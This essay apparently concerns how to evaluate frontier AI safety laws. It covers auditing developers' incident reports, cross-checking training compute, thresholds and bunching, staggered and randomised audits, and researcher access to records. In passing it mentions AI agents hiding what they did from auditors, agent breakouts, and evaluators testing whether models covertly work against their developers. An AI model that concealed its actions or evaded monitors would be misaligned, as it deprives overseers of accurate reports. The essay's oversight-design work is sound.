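US factories have to report their releases of certain chemicals to a public register, the Toxics Release Inventory. Reported air emissions fell by 48% during the 1990s, according to *Validity and Self-Reported Data* (Long, Stretesky and colleagues, 2023). In *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, De Marchi and Hamilton (2006) checked such falls against readings from more than 5,000 EPA air monitors, using reports on 12 chemicals from plants within 50 km of the monitors. Large drops in reported emissions did not always come with similar drops in the monitor readings.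 Part of the reported fall could therefore have come from changes in how plants reported, and an evaluation that credited a policy with all of it would then overstate the policy's effect.

Long and colleagues also examined the first digits of the reported figures. In many collections of numbers that span a wide range, about 30% begin with a 1 and fewer than 5% begin with a 9, a pattern called Benford's law. Invented or guessed figures tend not to follow it. The monitor readings had the expected kind of pattern, but the plants' own figures did not for lead and nitric acid, which Long and colleagues describe as the two most dangerous chemicals on the list.

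Neither test proves that a particular plant lied, because monitors also pick up pollution from other sources and the digit test applies to a whole set of reports. The digit test would be of little use for AI incidents, because half a dozen developers won't file enough numbers.

The comparison with outside measurements is more useful, but researchers have to repeat it. Zahran, Iverson and colleagues (2014) later found evidence that self-reported lead data had become more accurate. A correction based on one early audit could therefore be badly wrong five years later.

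### Estimating the reporting share from a sample of logs

An audit of logs can measure the reporting share directly. Suppose auditors search a random sample of a developer's logs and find n incidents, of which the developer had reported k. The estimate and its 95% margin of error are

share = k ÷ n

margin of error ≈ 1.96 × √(share × (1 − share) ÷ n)

If auditors find 50 incidents and the developer had reported 30 of them, the estimated share reported is 60%, give or take 14 percentage points. To cut the margin to 5 points, they would need to find about 370 incidents. The precision depends on how many incidents they find, not how many logs they read, and most logs contain no incident.

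Auditors can improve their chances of finding incidents by reading more of the suspicious logs and then weighting the results. Suppose a developer's agents complete a million sessions in a quarter. The developer's monitors flag 5,000 of them, and the developer reports 150 incidents, including minor ones.

- Auditors read 1,000 of the flagged sessions and find 40 incidents, which implies about 200 among all 5,000.
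- They read 20,000 of the other 995,000 sessions and find 2 incidents, which implies about 100 more.

The estimated total is 300, so the reporting share is about 50%. But the estimate for unflagged sessions is based on two incidents. Allowing for chance, those sessions could plausibly contain between 12 and 360 incidents, so the reporting share could be between 27% and 71%. That range is too wide to use for correcting an estimate of a policy's effect.

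Software could read all million sessions instead, and auditors could estimate how many incidents it misses by planting some. Suppose they add 50 realistic invented incidents to a copy of the logs, and the software finds 45, or 90%. It also finds 270 real incidents, which human auditors confirm. Dividing 270 by 0.9 again gives an estimated total of 300. With 50 planted incidents, the software's true detection rate probably lies between 79% and 96%, so the reporting share lies between 44% and 53%.

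This method assumes that real incidents are as easy to find as planted ones. If an agent tries to hide what it did, it will be harder to catch, and the true share of incidents found will be lower than the estimate.

The human confirmation matters because AI agents' analysis can be wrong. METR and Redwood Research had to delegate much of their analysis of the Hugging Face attack to AI agents because there was so much material. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, wrote that the agents' outputs were "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand" (quoted in Mother Jones, *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all*, 2026).

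Auditors also need to know that the list of sessions is complete. They can compare it with the chip-hours the developer recorded for its own use of its models, since a session missing from the list will still have used chips. To evaluate a policy, they should run the same procedure, with the same software and planted cases, before and after the policy begins.

### Cross-checking training compute

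Training compute is easier to check than incidents because other companies hold records of the same activity.

| Record | What it can reveal | What it cannot show |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cloud invoices | Rented chip-hours missing from the developer's ledger | What the chips were doing; any chips that the developer owns |
| Chip inventories, from sales records and site counts | A ceiling on total compute; whole clusters missing from the ledger | Whether chips were training, serving customers or idle; chips bought through intermediaries |
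| Electricity meters | Activity hour by hour, including whether a site went quiet during a pause | The purpose of the work; the number of operations |

Suppose a developer rents 50,000 chips for a 13-week quarter. The cloud company's invoices show 109 million chip-hours, but the developer's ledger accounts for only 90 million. At a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second per chip and 40% utilisation, the missing 19 million chip-hours could have performed 2.7×10^25 FLOP, more than twice the EU's threshold. The auditor can then ask the developer about the missing hours, which may have an innocent explanation, such as reserved chips that stood idle.

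Small discrepancies are harder to interpret. A 5% error in this developer's chip-hours corresponds to about 8×10^24 FLOP, just below the EU threshold. For a company with ten times as many chips, the same 5% could hide a run of 8×10^25 FLOP.

The chip inventory provides a different check by setting an upper limit on training compute. Running nonstop at full speed, 50,000 of these chips could perform at most 3.9×10^26 FLOP in the quarter. If a developer reports more, it has made a mistake or has chips elsewhere. A much lower figure may still be correct, because the developer may be using its chips to serve customers.

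Electricity meter readings are most useful for checking the reported dates of training. If each chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, a cluster of 50,000 chips draws about 70 megawatts when busy. If the developer reports that it stopped all training there for two weeks but the meter still shows 70 megawatts, either training continued or the chips moved to other work. Meter readings are a poor guide to the number of operations, since newer chips perform more operations with the same energy. A site with its own gas turbines also needs a meter on those.

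These checks are weaker when an AI developer is its own supplier. Google designs its own AI chips and runs its own cloud, so an invoice from its cloud business to its AI researchers is not independent evidence. Records from the factories that make the chips and from the electricity supplier would be better.

None of these records shows what a chip calculated. Yonadav Shavit (2023), in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, proposes a system in which chips occasionally save snapshots of the model's weights. The developer keeps a detailed record of the training run, and an inspector can repeat parts of the run to check that they lead to the saved snapshots. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six largely independent approaches to verification, including security features inside chips, separate devices attached to chips, and whistleblower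 programmes. They caution that nobody has yet built or stress-tested most of the technology.

These proposals have to work between governments that distrust each other, which is a harder problem than policy evaluation. Researchers mostly need a reliable trend to find out whether a law slowed training, and invoices and meters can probably confirm one.

### Making honest reports the cheaper choice

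A company that considers hiding an incident will compare the cost of reporting it with the risk of being caught. If reporting costs B, the chance of discovery is p, and the fine for concealment is F, then hiding the incident costs more than reporting it only if

p × (B + F) > B

Suppose filing a report would cost a company $2 million in legal fees and lost business, and that a company caught withholding the report bears this cost as well as a fine. If the chance of being caught is 20%, the fine has to exceed $8 million to make reporting the cheaper choice. If audits raise that chance to 50%, a fine just above $2 million is enough. Better auditing can therefore replace very large fines, which courts may hesitate to impose.

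The law has to punish false reports as well as missing ones. In the year De Marchi and Hamilton examined, fewer than 2% of the EPA's compliance cases concerned the Toxics Release Inventory, according to Long and colleagues, and often the target was a plant that had filed nothing. A plant therefore ran much less risk of enforcement if it filed a wrong number than if it didn't file.

Large fines for hiding incidents may lead developers to monitor less, because a developer can't be guilty of hiding an incident it never noticed. Monitoring should therefore be a duty in itself, with a minimum share of agent-hours that monitors must cover. A developer should face the full fine if it hides an incident it found, but little or no penalty if it met the minimum and still missed one. The quarterly figures on monitoring effort would show whether developers cut back when fines went up.

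Developers that report incidents promptly need some protection too. In American aviation, a pilot who reports an unintentional violation to a NASA-run programme within ten days can usually avoid a penalty. An AI law could also waive regulatory fines for developers that report on time, and still let victims sue. Like better monitoring, the waiver should start well before any safety rule that researchers hope to evaluate.

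Prosecutors also affect these incentives. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California's lawsuit against OpenAI cites 80 incidents that the attorney general says show a loss of control. OpenAI's rivals will have learned to disclose less if most of those incidents came from the company's own disclosures, and to disclose more if it had kept most of them secret.

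Employees often know about incidents that no audit would find, but they need a safe way to report them. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three staff for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Whoever is right, fewer employees will talk to evaluators if they think they could lose their jobs for it. A law should explicitly protect contact with assigned auditors and let staff report to the authority without telling their employer.

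### Illinois's audits and the embedded evaluators

Companies won't be able to cancel the independent audits that Illinois will require from 2028, which is an advantage over voluntary checks. But Gujarat's audits were compulsory too, and the regulator could close a plant that failed to submit one. Unless Illinois arranges otherwise, developers will presumably choose and pay their auditors, as companies do in most industries. The state has about a year to set up random re-checks, which would be the easiest part of the Gujarat package to add.

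Voluntary checks have started sooner than mandatory ones. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to embed outside evaluators in the company with access comparable to an employee's, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. The argument for embedding them is that many incidents happen long before a model is released. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident.

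Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun to receive employee-like access and would publish its results. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture. The Accenture arrangement looks the weakest by the standards of the pollution studies. Anthropic pays for the work directly, and the two companies already run a joint business group, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out. A group of evaluators has published an open letter opposing such commercial ties.

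OpenAI named four assessors on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*:

| Assessor | Task | Terms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a second assessment, of its monitors | Narrower than METR had proposed |
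| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks on site |
| Goodfire | Analysis of models' internal workings during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Mother Jones objects that OpenAI can in many cases approve the members of each team and choose which staff they talk to. Apollo's team can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or the team can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of Altman's promise of employee-level access. That seems right, although Apollo's freedom to describe what it could not check is valuable, because readers can then tell whether it found no problems or lacked the access to look for them.

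The main dispute has been over who controls publication. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites people familiar with the talks who said that, as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that evaluators it has worked with before decide what to publish, but that it reserves the right to approve reports from new ones. OpenAI said it removes confidential information but does not seek to approve the full text.

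None of these projects has the stated aim of estimating a reporting share, but some could do so with small changes. METR is already looking for misbehaviour that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed. If it searched a random sample of the run's logs for incidents and counted how many of those incidents OpenAI had already found, it could estimate the share that OpenAI detected in that run.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or disprove a developer's specific safety claims. One such claim could be that the developer reported at least 90% of its incidents in the previous quarter. Testing that claim every quarter, starting before the next major rule, would give researchers the correction they need.

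## Setting thresholds and start dates so that a comparison exists

Even accurate reports are of little use to an evaluator if every company starts filing them on the same day the new rule begins to apply to it. Lawmakers often create this problem without noticing when they choose a law's size threshold and start date.

A law can have two thresholds. The reporting threshold is the model size above which a developer must report data, and the duty threshold is the size above which it must also change its conduct, for example by having outsiders test its models. The main rule is to set the reporting threshold below the duty threshold and to start reporting before the duty takes effect. Evaluators then have data on some models that the duty doesn't affect, and baseline data on all reported models from before the duty began.

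Suppose that reporting covers models above 10^25 FLOP from 2027, and that a testing duty covers models above 10^26 from 2029. The incident rates per million agent-hours are:

| Training compute | Before the duty | After the duty | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10^25 to 10^26 (reporting only) | 4.0 | 4.4 | +10% |
| Above 10^26 (reporting and testing) | 6.0 | 4.5 | −25% |

Dividing 0.75 by 1.10 gives 0.68, so testing seems to have cut the rate by about 32%. If reporting had started only in 2029, evaluators would have had only the rates of 4.5 and 4.4 to compare, and might have concluded that testing had no effect. If reporting had covered only the larger models, they would have estimated a fall of 25%.

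A low reporting threshold also lengthens the baseline for companies that are still growing. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) puts the doubling time of training compute for notable models at six months. At that pace, the training compute of a developer's largest models would grow from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP in about 20 months, so the authority would have more than six quarters of data on the developer before the duty applied to it.

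*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that thresholds below the frontier may create unnecessary burdens. This is a good argument against a low duty threshold, but a weaker one against a low reporting threshold, because a short quarterly return is much cheaper than an audit. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank comparison of AI laws, cites a May 2026 count by Epoch AI of three models above 10^26 FLOP and about fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. A reporting threshold of 10^25 would therefore have covered about 18 models instead of three, and the companies responsible for many of them probably have compliance staff already.

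### Comparing models on either side of 10^26 FLOP

If developers report on both sides of a duty threshold, researchers can compare models just above it with models just below. A model trained with 1.05×10^26 FLOP is probably much like one trained with 9.5×10^25, except that the duty applies only to the first. This design is a regression discontinuity, and its usual form is

Y_i = α + τ·D_i + β1·(c_i − 26) + β2·D_i·(c_i − 26) + ε_i

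Y_i is the incident rate of model i, and c_i is the base-10 logarithm of its training compute, which equals 26 at the threshold. D_i is 1 above the threshold and 0 below it. α is the expected rate just below the threshold, β1 is the slope below the threshold, and β2 is how much the slope changes above it. The estimated effect is τ, the jump at the threshold, and ε_i is noise.

The design assumes that, without the reporting duty, incident rates would have changed smoothly across the threshold. A second rule with the same threshold breaks this assumption. California, New York, Illinois and South Korea all use 10^26, and CSIS traces its use in most of the state bills to President Biden's 2023 executive order. A jump in incident rates at 10^26 could therefore reflect any or all of these laws.

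The comparison also requires that developers cannot precisely control which side of the threshold their models fall on. It is doubtful that this holds, because a developer decides how long to train. Honest errors in estimating compute can also put a model on the wrong side.

The small number of models is a bigger problem. If the fifteen models between 10^25 and 10^26 were evenly spread on a logarithmic scale, only four or five would be within a factor of two of the threshold. If researchers compared four models below it with the three above, and incident rates typically varied between models by half their average, they could distinguish the duty's effect from chance only if the duty eliminated about 98% of incidents, even without fitting any slopes. The real comparison would be weaker, because CSIS attributes the three larger models to two companies, xAI and OpenAI.

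Researchers may have more models to compare later. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that 45 to 148 models will have exceeded 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2028. With 25 models on each side of the threshold and the same variation between models, the smallest fall researchers could detect would be about 28%, or nearly 60% if they fit a slope on each side. Researchers would still learn only about models near the threshold, which may not be the ones that worry people most.

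Researchers can't currently use the design under California's SB 53 anyway, because the statute only encourages developers to report incidents involving models below 10^26 FLOP (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). They would have outcomes for models above the threshold and almost none for models below it.

### Bunching and the $10,000 bank report

Developers can avoid a duty by keeping their models just under the threshold. Economists call the resulting cluster bunching. Some bank customers acted similarly after US rules from the early 1970s made banks report cash transactions of more than $10,000. They split large sums into smaller ones to avoid the reports, and Congress made this a crime in 1986. Dennis Hastert, a former Speaker of the House, pleaded guilty to it in 2015 after withdrawing about $950,000 in amounts below the threshold.

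Banks must add together cash transactions that they know one person made on the same day. They must also report suspicious transactions of $5,000 or more, including apparent attempts to stay under the $10,000 reporting threshold. An AI law needs both safeguards. SB 53 has a version of the aggregation rule, because it counts later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications towards a model's total compute. It has no equivalent of the rule on suspicious transactions, so a developer that stops a run at 9.7×10^25 FLOP, just under the 10^26 threshold, may have nothing to report about that model.

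Researchers usually detect bunching by comparing the number of observations just below a threshold with the number they would expect from the surrounding range. With so few large training runs, this is weak evidence. If they expect one run in the band just below 10^26, they will find three or more about 8% of the time by chance. The other fields in a ledger of training runs are more informative:

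| What the developer does | What the ledger would contain |
| --- | --- |
| Stops a run just below the threshold | An earlier plan for a larger run, and an early end date |
| Splits one run into two | Two runs with the same parent model or closely matching dates |
| Relabels training as an experiment | A changed purpose, or a shift in chip-hours between categories |
| Lowers its estimate | A new method, or a gap between the model-based and chip-based figures |

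Each of these can have an innocent explanation. For instance, a developer may stop early because the model has stopped improving. A ledger entry gives an auditor a reason to ask to see the internal discussion of that decision, and several similar entries from one company would be hard to explain away.

Bunching just below the threshold can make a reporting duty look more effective than it is. If the developers that avoid the duty are also the least careful, incident rates just below the threshold will be unusually high. Researchers can exclude the models closest to the threshold, but few would remain to compare. If they have developers' original training plans, they can at least measure the avoidance. A developer that planned a run of 1.3×10^26 FLOP and stopped at 9.7×10^25 used about a quarter less compute than planned, and if the duty was the reason, that reduction is one of the law's effects.

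### When the threshold moves

Inflation has steadily lowered the real value of the $10,000 reporting threshold, so banks have had to report more and more ordinary transactions. A fixed compute threshold similarly covers more models as training runs grow. Kumar and Manning forecast that 103 to 306 models will exceed the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. This is a rough extrapolation from trends between 2017 and 2023, and the public counts behind such forecasts don't agree well. About 30 models were counted above the threshold in April 2025, but the count that CSIS cites for more than a year later comes to about 18.

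They also examine a threshold that moves with the frontier, covering only models trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest training run so far. Their median forecast is that it would cover a steady 14 to 16 new models a year, which would suit a small regulator. But a developer might not know whether the law covered its model, because that would depend on a rival's compute, which may be secret.

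The best arrangement for evaluation is probably a fixed reporting threshold with a moving duty threshold above it. When a rival trains a much larger model, an older model may fall below the duty threshold while its developer still has to report on it. Researchers can then see whether its incident rate rises after the duty ends. If the reporting threshold moves too, reports on the model stop just when they would be most informative.

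California will face this choice from 1 January 2027, when its Department of Technology must start recommending each year whether to update SB 53's definitions, including that of a frontier model. The statute uses the same definition for incident reporting and for the other duties, so raising the threshold from 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP would end mandatory incident reports on every model between those two levels. The legislature can avoid this by giving incident reporting its own definition, with a threshold of 10^26 FLOP or lower.

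### Three state laws and the same few companies

SB 53 partly follows the main rule. All frontier developers must report incidents, but heavier duties, such as publishing a framework for managing catastrophic risk, apply only to those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. (CSIS wrongly says the whole law covers only developers above that line.) Smaller frontier developers could therefore serve as a comparison group for the heavier duties.

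There may be hardly any companies that train a model with at least 10^26 operations and have revenue below $500 million. At $2 to $3 an hour for a chip that sustains 4×10^14 operations a second, a run of 10^26 operations costs roughly $140 million to $210 million. A company that meets both conditions is probably a start-up with rich investors and few customers, so its incident rate would be a poor guide to what OpenAI's would have been without the heavier duties.

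Enforcement also changes at the $500 million revenue threshold. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires every frontier developer to report incidents, but its civil penalties apply only to large ones. For that reason alone, developers above the threshold are likely to report a larger share of their incidents. A modest penalty for smaller developers would make the two groups easier to compare.

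Comparing a company with its own past is more promising. A company's status each year depends on its revenue in the previous calendar year, so a developer that first passes $500 million in 2027 takes on the heavier duties on 1 January 2028. If it was already a frontier developer, it will have been reporting incidents before then. Evaluators would also need its agent-hours, because a company whose revenue has just passed $500 million is probably growing fast.

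The three states' different start dates provide little basis for comparison, because the laws cover much the same companies. By the time New York's law takes effect, most of the companies it covers will have spent a year complying with California's. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as a de facto national standard, because developers use the same models in all three states and across the country. California's reporting requirement also began at the same time as its heavier duties, so the state has no mandatory reports from before those duties applied.

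The laws have also influenced each other. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, uses the term "Sacramento Effect" for how quickly New York aligned its law with California's. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that the amendment replaced a compute-based definition of a large developer with one based on revenue. Companies may have started preparing for the older version, so an evaluator needs the date of each draft as well as the date the law took effect.

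If companies adopt the same practices everywhere, a comparison between places will miss most of the effect:

estimated effect = true effect × (1 − s)

Here s is the effect in the comparison group as a fraction of the effect in the covered group. Suppose a law cuts the incident rate by 20% in New York, where it applies, and companies extend 90% of that improvement to everyone else. Comparing New York with Texas would then show a fall of only about 2%, and the law would appear to have almost no effect.

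Illinois offers the best of the remaining comparisons. Its audit and framework requirements start on 1 January 2028, but the same companies already publish frameworks for California, so the audit is the main new duty on that date. By then California will have two years of incident reports, which researchers can use as a baseline for an interrupted time series.

Illinois may also have a year of its own incident reports. Reporting there now looks more likely to start in 2027 than in 2028, the date given by the National Law Review. An engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* delays the frameworks and audits but gives no later date for incident reports. Wilson Sonsini, a law firm, gives January 2027 as the start date for most provisions of the signed Act. If reporting does start in 2027, Illinois has followed the main rule on timing, perhaps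 unintentionally.

The EU's lower threshold also helps, because developers must report serious incidents there for models above 10^25 FLOP, including the fifteen or so below the American threshold of 10^26. If the AI Office shared the figures, researchers could check whether incidents fell more among models above 10^26 than among smaller ones when the Illinois audits began. This would be a supporting check at best, because the EU defines incidents differently from the US and a company may improve its smaller models at the same time. Researchers could not use it to evaluate the EU's own duties, because those also begin at 10^25.

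A federal standard should also disrupt New York's incident records less than California's, because developers that switch to it must still send New York copies of their reports.

### Staggered start dates

Lawmakers can create comparisons by starting a duty at different times for different groups. Evaluators can then use the groups that start later to estimate what would have happened to the earlier ones without the duty. But the usual regression, with one term for each group, one for each period and one for the policy, can be badly wrong if the policy's effect grows over time.

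Suppose that two groups begin with 10 incidents per million agent-hours. A duty lowers the rate by 2 in its first year and by 6 in its second, and nothing else changes:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early group (duty starts in year 2) | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| Late group (duty starts in year 3) | 10 | 10 | 8 |

From year 1 to year 2, the early group falls by 2 and the late group doesn't change, which correctly gives an effect of −2. From year 2 to year 3, the late group falls by 2 while the early group falls by 4, because the duty's effect on it is still growing. Using the early group as the comparison for the late group therefore gives an effect of +2. The ordinary regression averages these two estimates to zero, although the duty lowered the rate by 3.3 on average across the group-years it covered.

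The newer methods, which compare only with groups not yet under the duty, would give an estimate of −2 for year 2 and none for year 3, when no such group is left. Estimating the effect after two years therefore requires at least one group that starts two years after the first.

The groups must also be separate, so staggering start dates by state achieves little for AI. Lawmakers could instead stagger a duty by data centre, model version or test environment. They could also start different duties at different times, such as monitoring rules a year before containment rules, so that each has its own before-and-after comparison.

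### Random inspections in California

Random assignment is the most reliable way to create a comparison group, and a regulator has already used it. From 1996 to 2006, California's workplace safety agency randomly chose some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 inspected workplaces with 409 that were eligible but not chosen. The study matched each inspected workplace with one in the same industry and region, picking the closest in number of employees when there was a choice.

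In testimony to Congress, Levine (2012) reported that inspections reduced annual injuries by 9.4% and the cost of injury claims by 26%. The improvement lasted at least five years. Inspected firms were no more likely to close, and the researchers found no significant effect on jobs, pay or sales.

Randomness mattered because many inspections follow an accident or a complaint. Comparing inspected workplaces with others therefore has the same problems as studying a pause that follows an incident. AISP's *OSHA Inspections Low Cost RCT Summary* (2014) warns that estimates based on matching or regression can be highly inaccurate for this kind of question.

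The choice of outcome mattered just as much. Most earlier studies had used employers' legally required injury logs. Inspectors often find these logs incomplete and order improvements, so recorded injuries can rise after an inspection even if the workplace has become safer. Levine notes that in the late 1980s, regulators imposed multi-million-dollar fines on a few large plants for poor records, and the injury rates reported by very large manufacturing plants then more than doubled. He and his colleagues used workers' compensation claims instead, because an inspection doesn't change anyone's incentive to record those.

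The study covered only single-site firms in one state, and it measured the effect of being inspected rather than of knowing an inspector might come. If the threat alone made the comparison workplaces safer, the programme's full benefit was larger than 9.4%.

Levine also warns against judging a scheme by its members when firms need a good record to join. If 100 firms with average injury rates adopt a useless safety method, some will have fewer injuries two years later by chance. If only those firms can join the scheme, the method will seem to have made its members safer. An AI law that exempted developers with few incidents would mislead evaluators in the same way.

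### Randomising audits without withholding protection

No authority oversees 818 frontier developers, so an AI version would have to randomise within companies. Suppose developers run 200 similar test environments, and a lottery assigns 100 to be audited in the next six months and the other 100 afterwards. If, during those six months, the first group has 36 breakouts and the second has 60, the audits seem to have reduced breakouts by 40%. If both groups ran for the same number of agent-hours and incidents were independent, the 95% confidence interval for that reduction is about 9% to 60%.

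The breakout count should come from an automated monitor that works the same way in both groups, as the compensation claims did in California. If it came from auditors' findings, the audited group would look worse simply because it had been examined. Staff may also apply lessons from an audit to environments still waiting for one, which would make the estimated benefit too small. Assigning whole teams or sites to each group would reduce this spillover but leave fewer units to compare.

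Many people will object that a lottery leaves some of the public unprotected for the sake of research. This objection rules out a lottery for any safeguard that lawmakers have good reason to think will prevent deaths. Users and bystanders never agreed to take part, and one AI failure could harm far more people than one unsafe workshop. Such a safeguard should cover every developer from the first day, and evaluators should rely on a baseline instead.

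The objection is much weaker against randomising audits. Every environment must still follow the same safety rules, and the lottery decides only where auditors go first. If they can examine 20 environments a month, 200 will take ten months in any order. A random order does little harm when nobody knows which environments are most dangerous. When the authority does know, it should audit those immediately and leave them out of the lottery. Levine says that about half of US workplace inspections respond to complaints or accidents, so targeted and random inspections can coexist.

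Requiring companies to report before their other duties begin need not delay protection, since most laws already give companies time to prepare. California's governor signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, about three months before it took effect, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, almost 18 months before the audits begin. Companies need that time to hire auditors and write procedures, but they could start counting incidents and agent-hours within weeks. In Illinois, that would have given evaluators about five quarters of data before the audits begin.

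## Giving researchers access while protecting secrets

Evaluators can learn little from even a well-timed law if they can't see the records it produces or match them to one another. Suppose one office holds incident reports under each model's public name, a second holds training runs under the developer's internal code names, and a third holds agent-hours only for each company as a whole. Nobody could then calculate the incident rate of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, even if every record were accurate.

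Linking records can also supply information that any one of them lacks. Wei and Heim describe a study estimating that 91% of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft reached the US aviation regulator's reporting systems. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports and added detail to another 7% that others had filed. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (2024) similarly argues for linking AI incidents to usage data, which could help developers choose safeguards.

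### What has to survive until the analysis

Each developer, model version, training run and incident needs an identifier that never changes, even if the company merges or renames the model. To connect an incident with training compute, a researcher must match the incident to a model version, the version to its runs, and the runs to a developer. If a tenth of the matches fail at each step, only about 73% of incidents remain usable. The losses probably won't be random, because staff are most likely to lose track of withdrawn models, and companies withdraw some models because of incidents.

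The authority can replace names with codes and still let researchers link the files, but it needs a secret key to generate the codes. If it hashed each company's name without a key, anyone could hash the names of ten likely companies and see which codes matched.

Researchers also need the version history of each record. Under the EU's Code of Practice, companies update their report on an open incident every four weeks and file a final report within 60 days of resolving it, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025). The authority should be able to reproduce the whole file as it stood on any past date. Otherwise, two researchers who run the same code six months apart may get different answers without knowing why.

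A data dictionary should list every field's meaning, unit and permitted values, and the date of each change to them. CSET found that voluntary reporting in US healthcare had produced data that analysts could not compare.

Companies have to keep records long enough to cover the baseline, the follow-up and the time researchers need for their work. Suppose reporting begins in January 2027 and a safety duty takes effect in January 2029. Five years of follow-up and two years of approvals and analysis take the study to the end of 2035, so the earliest records have to last nine years. The EU Code's minimum is five years, so a company that kept only to that minimum could delete its first records in January 2032, two years before the follow-up ends.

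Full logs are bulky and contain users' data, so nine years may be too long to keep them. The short evaluation records take up almost no space, and the authority should keep them indefinitely. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* recommends that laws specify which data developers must preserve.

### Four ways to open the records

| Access | Protection | Cost | Designs it allows |
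| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Published aggregates | Industry totals only; staff withhold any that reveal too much | Low | Interrupted time series, if the totals are monthly or quarterly |
| De-identified files | No names, broader dates and size bands, and a licence that forbids re-identification | Moderate; staff have to prepare each release | Time series by type of incident; difference-in-differences only if the file shows which developers a policy covered |
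| Secure research centre | Records stay on the authority's computers; staff vet the researchers and check all results before they leave | High, with months of waiting | All three main designs, including links to outside data |
| Analysis run by the agency | Researchers write code using an invented file with the same fields; staff run it on the real one | Moderate to set up, plus staff time for every run | All three, if researchers can specify the analysis without seeing the data |

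Repeated requests can reveal a single developer's figures even under the last option, which looks the safest. A researcher who gets a total for all six developers, and then a total for five of them, can subtract to find the sixth developer's figure. Staff therefore have to compare each new result with everything they have already released. Researchers also can't spot odd entries themselves, such as a quarter in which a developer entered its agent-hours in thousands.

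A secure centre is the better main route for giving researchers access to AI data, because the data will be new and full of mistakes, and the people using it are the most likely to notice them. Agency-run code would suit simple checks and replicating published results.

### Why anonymity fails with fewer than ten companies

Removing names doesn't protect frontier developers as it would a company that resembles thousands of others, because there are few of them and they are well known. SB 53 requires them to publish the release date of each frontier model they deploy. If a file replaced "OpenAI" with "Developer 3" but kept the month each model version came out, a reader could identify the company in minutes. A two-week gap in training in August 2026 would identify it just as easily.

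Blurring the dates of pauses would protect the companies but make the file useless for evaluation, because anyone studying a pause has to know which developer paused and when. Newspapers have already published both the names and the dates.

Published industry totals can also reveal a single company's figures. Suppose six developers' agents work 100 million hours in a quarter, with 70 million at the largest company, 25 million at the second and 5 million at the other four combined. The second company can subtract its own hours from the total and learn that the largest had at most 75 million, about 7% above the true figure. Statistical agencies often withhold totals for this reason.

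Another method, differential privacy, adds enough random noise that nobody can tell much about any one participant from the result. For a simple total, a common version uses noise with a standard deviation of

√2 × C ÷ ε

C is the most that one participant could contribute, and a smaller ε means stronger protection. If a single developer could account for up to 25 incidents and ε is 1, the noise has a standard deviation of about 35. That much noise would make the published figure useless if the industry had 40 incidents in total, but it would hardly matter in a total of 40,000, which is why the method works for large populations.

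Annual totals also hide when a change happened. Suppose a rule starts on 1 July and cuts incidents from 12 a month to 4, giving a total of 96 for the year. A steady 8 incidents a month without any rule would give the same total. The next year's total would distinguish the two cases, but by then developers would have released new models, and other laws might have taken effect.

An event study needs separate figures for covered and comparison developers in each period before and after a policy starts. A single annual total for the whole industry doesn't separate the periods or the two groups. Quarterly figures for each developer would be enough for a basic event study, but the authority couldn't publish them without revealing whose they were.

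### Candour without rates in aviation

NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* reports that a United Airlines crew had an incident in October 1974 that foreshadowed a fatal accident, but the warning did not reach anyone outside the company. Two months later, TWA Flight 514 crashed on its approach to Washington, killing all 92 people on board.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a voluntary reporting programme the following May. According to *Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*, pilots and others distrusted it because the agency collecting the reports could also punish them, even though the FAA had promised not to use the reports that way. The FAA therefore asked NASA, which has no enforcement role in aviation, to run the programme. It became the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) in 1976.

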